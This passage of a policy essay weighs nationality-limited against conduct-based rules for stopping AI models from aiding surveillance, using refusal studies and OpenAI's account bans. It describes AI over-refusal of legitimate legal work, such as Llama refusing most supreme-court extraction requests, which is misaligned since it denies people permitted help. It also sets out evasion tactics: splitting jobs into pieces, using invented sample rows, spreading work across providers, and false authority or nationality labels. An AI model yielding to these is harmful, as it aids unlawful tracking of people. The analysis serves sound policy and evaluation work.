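The results varied a lot by category. ChatGPT helped with all four requests for combined systems and six of the seven for infrastructure, but with only two of the seven for automated monitoring and four of the eleven for disinformation and censorship. Most people wouldn't count disinformation as surveillance. Without that category, ChatGPT helped with 29 of 44 requests, or about 66%.

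Infrastructure requests probably got so much help because they read like ordinary engineering. One concerned number-plate readers across a whole metropolitan area, which a traffic department might want. Another concerned microphones hidden in an apartment, which are harder to explain innocently, although police do install them under warrants.

The 60% figure doesn't establish how often ChatGPT usually helps with surveillance, because the 55 prompts were not a representative sample and Hussain had revised them after pilot tests on ChatGPT. One person coded the answers, each request ran once without added persuasion, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which model version the website was using. The study also didn't test matching innocent requests, so it can't show whether ChatGPT distinguishes surveillance from similar legitimate work.

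A model that helps with surveillance has not necessarily failed to recognise it, because its training may allow it to answer such requests. To measure recognition, a researcher would have to give the model a written rule and ask whether the request breaks it. Most of the examples Hussain describes are requests for designs, methods or code, whereas the analyst with the phone file also supplies the records, which gives the model more evidence of what he is doing.

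### When the request admits the harm

Models do much better when the request makes the harmful purpose obvious. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) contains 585 prompts about political and social harms, 98 of them on surveillance, and excludes requests that could plausibly be innocent. One surveillance prompt is a request for AI systems that create fake online personas to infiltrate and monitor political groups.

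An automated classifier called HarmBench assessed whether each response carried out the harmful request. On the surveillance prompts, with no attempt to trick the models, it classified as harmful 6% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4, 10% from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16% from GPT-4o and 36% from Mistral-7B, a small open model. The models tested date from 2023 to mid-2025, so current ones may behave differently.

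Hussain ran the same classifier on ChatGPT's responses to the plain requests, and it labelled 57.4% of them harmful. The scoring method therefore probably doesn't explain the large gap between this and GPT-4o's 16%. The models and some classifier settings differed, but the main cause is most likely that Hussain included requests that look like ordinary technical work.

Refusal rates were also high for requests to violate the laws of war. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) wrote 322 prompts that sought violations of international humanitarian law, based on 161 rules collected by the Red Cross, and tested them on eight models from late 2024 and early 2025. The models refused between 88.8% (Mistral Large) and 100% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the prompts. The researchers had chosen unambiguous cases, such as a question about the best tactics for terrorising a local population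 into submission. They found the models weaker on more complex prompts that used technical language or requested code.

These two studies support the fairly narrow claim that models usually refuse forbidden conduct when the user admits to it. A rule based on nationality is also easy to apply in those circumstances. If the analyst typed "Track these Americans without a warrant", a model could refuse without inferring anyone's citizenship. The conduct-based rule has an advantage only if a model can still recognise the conduct when the user doesn't state a purpose.

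### What a provider can see over time

A provider can sometimes learn a user's purpose from a series of requests. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China that had used ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool. Hussain recounts that the tool was meant to find human rights demonstrations and pass the results to Chinese authorities. Debugging it could have looked like work for a marketing firm, but the operators also had ChatGPT write sales pitches that described where the results would go.

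OpenAI has since reported several similar bans. OpenAI's June 2025 case study *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes a small network of accounts that did surveillance-themed research, among other things. In October 2025 the company reported banning a user who wanted project plans and promotional material for a "social media listening tool", supposedly for a government client. According to IT Brew (2025), OpenAI said the users it described had sought designs and publicity but had not put the monitoring into practice. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that other accounts breached OpenAI's national security policies by seeking help with profiling dissidents. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts that used the company's models to help design monitoring systems.

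The bans are good evidence that a provider can act on conduct. OpenAI could read the code, project plans and sales pitches without establishing the citizenship of anyone the tools would monitor. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also describes users who asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports, which revealed the precautions they were taking to avoid exposure.

But OpenAI also had clues about who the requesters were. The 2025 network wrote its prompts in Chinese and was mostly active during business hours in mainland China, and the user with the listening tool may have connected through a virtual private network. A company in Ohio with the same project plan might have attracted less attention. The reports can't show how many such companies OpenAI missed. And by the time OpenAI bans a user, the model has already given some help.

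Requesters can also spread the work across providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company was increasingly disrupting groups that appeared to use several AI models, and its February 2026 report of the same name repeats the point. If one company's model cleans the data and another's identifies the people in it, neither provider has the whole job in its logs.

### "Mass surveillance" and work that resembles it

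Critics of conduct-based rules most often complain that nobody has defined the conduct. "Mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law, and Wittes gives lawful examples that fit the ordinary sense of the words. The Pentagon could film everyone who walks up to its doors and match their faces against pictures of known terrorists, a satellite could film traffic, and a public health agency could collect a whole country's vaccination records.

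Thephrase "mass surveillance" gets even broader when AI is involved. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control says that giving an AI any kind of mass data collection to look at is mass surveillance "by simple definition". If he is right, a ban on mass surveillance would stop a model from summarising the census. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University says that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans". A senior official told Axios that there was a "considerable gray area" around Anthropic's limits and that negotiating individual uses with the company was unworkable. Asaro accepts that the official may be right about the difficulty, but suspects that officials might call it a grey area because they want to do the surveillance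 without saying so.

A drafter can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving out the phrase "mass surveillance". The rule "Do not link bulk location records to individual people" specifies the data and the operation, and it permits traffic counts and the census summary. Adding "of Americans" to "mass surveillance" keeps the vague phrase and makes the rule depend on a fact the model doesn't have.

Precise wording leaves gaps. The rule on location records doesn't cover bank payments, so an agency could identify the same people through their card purchases. Somebody would have to add payments to the rule, then medical records, and so on. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes this problem for AI systems that follow laws. A capable system that follows only the letter of a law may find the closest alternative that the wording allows. To follow the spirit of the law,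 it has to infer the law's purpose, which requires the judgment that precise wording was supposed to replace.

Wittes would separate spying from disease monitoring by asking whether the government acknowledges the collection. Data it gathers openly, for purposes other than intelligence, law enforcement or defense, would presumptively fall outside the ban. This distinction seems sensible for a court but is a poor one for a model, because a table of test results may look the same whether a health department published it or an intelligence agency stole it.

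The form of the output is easier to see. A list of patients with their addresses identifies everyone on it, whereas a weekly count of measles cases by county doesn't identify anyone in most counties. But some good public health work needs the list. Officials tracing a measles outbreak have to find and contact the people who sat near an infected passenger, and the steps are much the same as those for tracing who sat near a dissident.

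Innocent lookalikes also matter because they are common while forbidden requests are rare, which is a problem for conduct classifiers just as it is for nationality classifiers. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are forbidden surveillance, and a classifier catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 91% of its flags are wrong.

But the provider can correct some of these mistakes, because staff can read each flagged request and will often find that it concerns traffic or measles. Even the most careful reading, though, wouldn't reveal whether the owners of 330 phones are Americans.

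### Large jobs in small pieces

A model judges a request by what is in it, so a requester can hide a large job by splitting it into smaller requests. On separate days, the analyst could ask for code that removes duplicate rows, a function that finds the place where a device spends most nights, and a way to match coordinates to postal addresses. Programmers at delivery companies ask for all of these things. Combined, the answers make a program that finds where phone owners live.

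He also doesn't need to upload the file. He can paste in ten invented rows, have the model write the program, and run it on a million real records on his own computer. The model has then done an important part of the work without receiving anyone's location. A provider that keeps his history might notice the pattern, but it has no access to the computer where he runs the program.

AI agents make this division of labour more common. Scientific American reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, can coordinate a team of agents that split a complex task and work on the parts at the same time. An agent that receives one part may have no information about the purpose of the whole task. Coordination by an agent could also help enforcement, because the agent that assigns the work needs the overall plan, and a provider could apply the rule to that agent. The provider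 can't do that if a human analyst makes the plan and opens a new conversation for each part.

None of this helps a nationality-limited rule, because neither the ten invented rows nor a function that finds where a phone spends the night contains any nationalities. Splitting a job removes some of the evidence of conduct and usually all of the evidence about the targets. But because jobs can be split, the conduct-based rule works best against requesters who aren't trying to evade it, which is a serious weakness in a rule meant to restrain intelligence agencies.

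### Warrants, consent and claims of authority

Exceptions to a conduct-based rule usually depend on a warrant or on consent, and both are facts outside the conversation. If the analyst types "I have a court order", the claim is about as hard for the model to verify as "They are all foreign".

Experiments suggest that models handle such claims erratically. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four small open models on harmless requests about topics such as violence and crime, with and without an opening such as "I am a defense lawyer" or a claim to work for a national supreme court. Refusals generally rose by a factor of between 2 and 20 when the claim was added, even though it gave a professional reason for the request. The exception was Qwen 3, which almost never refused either way.

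The effect also appeared with real legal documents. The researchers gave the models 1,652 paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments and asked them to extract the key information. Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% of the English versions when the user claimed no role and 69.0% when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. Gemma 4 refused almost none in either case. Llama would therefore have refused most of these requests from a supreme court clerk who described her job truthfully.

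These models had about eight billion parameters or fewer, which makes them far smaller than the ones the Pentagon buys. Their reaction was the opposite of what Hu found in experiments with automated reviewers, where unsupported claims of authorisation made approval more likely. Claiming authorisation may therefore get a dishonest user more help from one model and an honest user less help from another. Neither result suggests that models can judge whether the claim is true.

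A claim about a warrant is easier to check than a claim about nationality, though. A search usually has one order, and someone in the requester's own government issued it, whereas the nationality of each of the 330 people in the Frankfurt file has to be checked separately. Consent matters less for bulk data, because a model can presume that strangers haven't consented.

### Six requests under both rules

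The table applies the two kinds of rule to six requests. The nationality-limited rule forbids surveillance of US persons. The conduct-based rule forbids using bulk records to identify or follow individuals, writing software to do so, and following a single phone without an order that names it. Brad Carson posed the question about the mosque to illustrate the possible gap in OpenAI's ban on "tracking" and "monitoring".

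| Request | Fact the nationality-limited rule needs, and whether the request contains it | Likely error | Fact the conduct-based rule needs, and whether the request contains it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a million phone records by owner | The owners' status: no | Helps with Americans' phones or refuses a foreign file | Whether the output links records to people: yes | Refuses a justified intelligence search |
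| Who went to the mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York? | The status of everyone who matches: only a hint, from the city | Helps if told that the worshippers are foreign | Whether it picks people out of bulk records: yes, if the model knows what it is searching | Refuses to investigate a real threat |
| Translate a named foreign officer's messages | His status: nearly always | Misses a dual citizen, or Americans who write to him | Whether this is bulk work: yes, for one batch | Misses a mass job that arrives one person at a time |
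| Write code to match faces from an unnamed city's street cameras | The residents' status: no | Guesses the city wrongly | Whether the code identifies passers-by: yes | Refuses a search for a missing child |
| Count measles cases by county | The patients' status: roughly, from the counties | Refuses harmless "disease surveillance" of Americans | Whether the output identifies anyone: usually | Reports a single case that neighbours can identify |
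| Map one suspect's phone under a warrant | The suspect's status: seldom | Helps or refuses on a guess | Whether a warrant names the phone: only the requester's claim | Accepts a false claim or refuses a true one |

Six hand-picked examples can't give an error rate, and a critic of conduct-based rules could pick six on which those rules do worse. The nationality-limited rule does well on the foreign officer's messages. If the conduct-based rule covered surveillance of individuals without their consent, as Anthropic's general policy does, it would also block the translation of those messages.

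The likely errors also differ. The model often can't determine whether the nationality-limited rule applies. Under the conduct-based rule, it can often recognise that somebody is about to identify people from bulk records, but not whether there is a good enough reason. The mosque query would read the same whether it came from an official who dislikes Muslims or from one who has learned of a planned attack in New York. So conduct is usually easier to recognise, but the model may still need help to decide what should happen next.

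### A default for everyone, with exceptions

A combined design would apply the conduct-based rule to everyone by default, whatever their nationality. An accountable body, such as a court or an agency's oversight office, could then grant an exception after examining the legal process and, where it matters, the targets' nationality. The model would only need to confirm that a current exception covers the request.

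In the search for fighters at the abandoned cement factory in Syria, the model would by default refuse to identify the people whose phones appear there. To get an exception, the analyst would have to explain the search to the oversight office, which can look at the source of the data and ask the military for a list of its soldiers' devices. A useful exception might read, "Identify phones inside the factory building between 1 and 31 May, after removing the listed American devices. Expires 30 June." A named official would sign it, and an auditor could later compare it with what the analyst did.

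Nationality still matters in this design, but only after someone applies for an exception. The retired teacher in Lisbon and the engineer from Pune both have the default protection. Misclassifying the teacher as foreign harms her only if the office has also approved a search of a file that contains her phone.

The effect could be large. The illustrative classifier for a million people missed 2,500 of the 50,000 who were protected. Suppose the oversight office is no better at determining nationality, exceptions cover a tenth of the files, and protected people are spread evenly across all the files. Then 250 protected people would lose their protection by mistake. But the agency couldn't run these searches on the other nine-tenths of the files, including any that contained only foreigners.

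The combined design also addresses one of the Pentagon's complaints, Emil Michael's objection to having to call Anthropic for an exception during an operation. The government would grant its own exceptions, and no company would judge whether a military search was justified. Officials could approve some exceptions in advance, such as one for locating Americans during an evacuation, and review each use afterwards. The Pentagon would probably still dislike the default, because it restricts searches that the law now permits.

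An agency could put the check in the software that passes requests to the model, instead of training the model to apply it. The software would reject any bulk identification job that had no valid exception. This would avoid some of the unexpected refusals in the appeals court's record, and the Department could test the check like any other software. However, the agency would control the software, so the provider would need a way to confirm that nobody had switched the check off.

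The greatest danger is that exceptions become routine. The NSA had about 350,000 targets under Section 702 in 2025. If each had needed an exception, somebody would have had to approve nearly 1,000 a day and could not have considered most of them carefully. The design is more realistic if it applies only to bulk jobs and leaves surveillance of individually chosen foreign accounts to the existing procedures. An agency can keep approvals rare when it wants to, as the DIA did when it approved five searches of its US location data in two and a half years.

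If an agency's own lawyers grant the exceptions and nobody outside reviews them, the combined design could allow "all lawful uses" and add only a form. The form would give investigators a signed statement to check, but it wouldn't stop a determined agency. An outside court would be a stronger but slower check. A company can ask for one in its contract, but only a legislature can create it.

### Changing only the target's nationality

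None of the studies of surveillance requests described here isolates the effect of the target's nationality. Pandey and colleagues compared results by region and found that some models gave more harmful help with prompts about Latin America, the United States and the United Kingdom. But the acts and historical events in the prompts also differed by region, so the comparison can't show the effect of changing only the target's nationality.

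An inexpensive experiment could test this. Researchers would write perhaps 300 requests, some for surveillance and others for similar but innocent work, and give a model several versions of each. Four versions would differ only in whether they describe the people in the data as American, German or Syrian, or give no nationality. A fifth would change an irrelevant detail, such as the make of the phones, to show how much such details affect the answers.

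Kucherenko and colleagues used this kind of paired design for claims of legal authority, and the same statistical test would work here. Suppose the model refuses both the American and the German version of 120 requests and helps with both versions of 105. It refuses only the American version of $b = 60$ requests and only the German version of $c = 15$. McNemar's test uses just the requests where the answers differ:

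$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-15)^2}{75} = 27.$$

If nationality made no difference, a value above about 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so a result of 27 would be strong evidence that the model treats the two groups differently.

That result would also be a warning, because a user could turn a refusal into help on those 60 requests by changing a word. To test whether the model detects a false label, the researchers could add versions in which the label conflicts with the data, for instance by calling the phone owners German when every location point is in Columbus. A model that relied on the label alone would help about as often as it did with real German data.

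The experiment should also vary the conduct while keeping the nationality fixed. The model would receive the same phone records in both versions, but count the devices in one and name their owners in the other. The researchers should also test whether the model can recognise a violation separately from whether it is willing to carry out the request. They could give the model each written rule and ask whether the request breaks it, with "cannot tell" as a permitted answer. When the rule is limited by nationality and the file contains only scrambled, unlabelled identifiers, "cannot tell" is correct, and a model that confidently answered yes or no would be guessing. If models could usually answer correctly for the conduct-based rule but had to choose "cannot tell" for the nationality-limited one, that result would support the conduct-based rule much more directly than any count of refusals.
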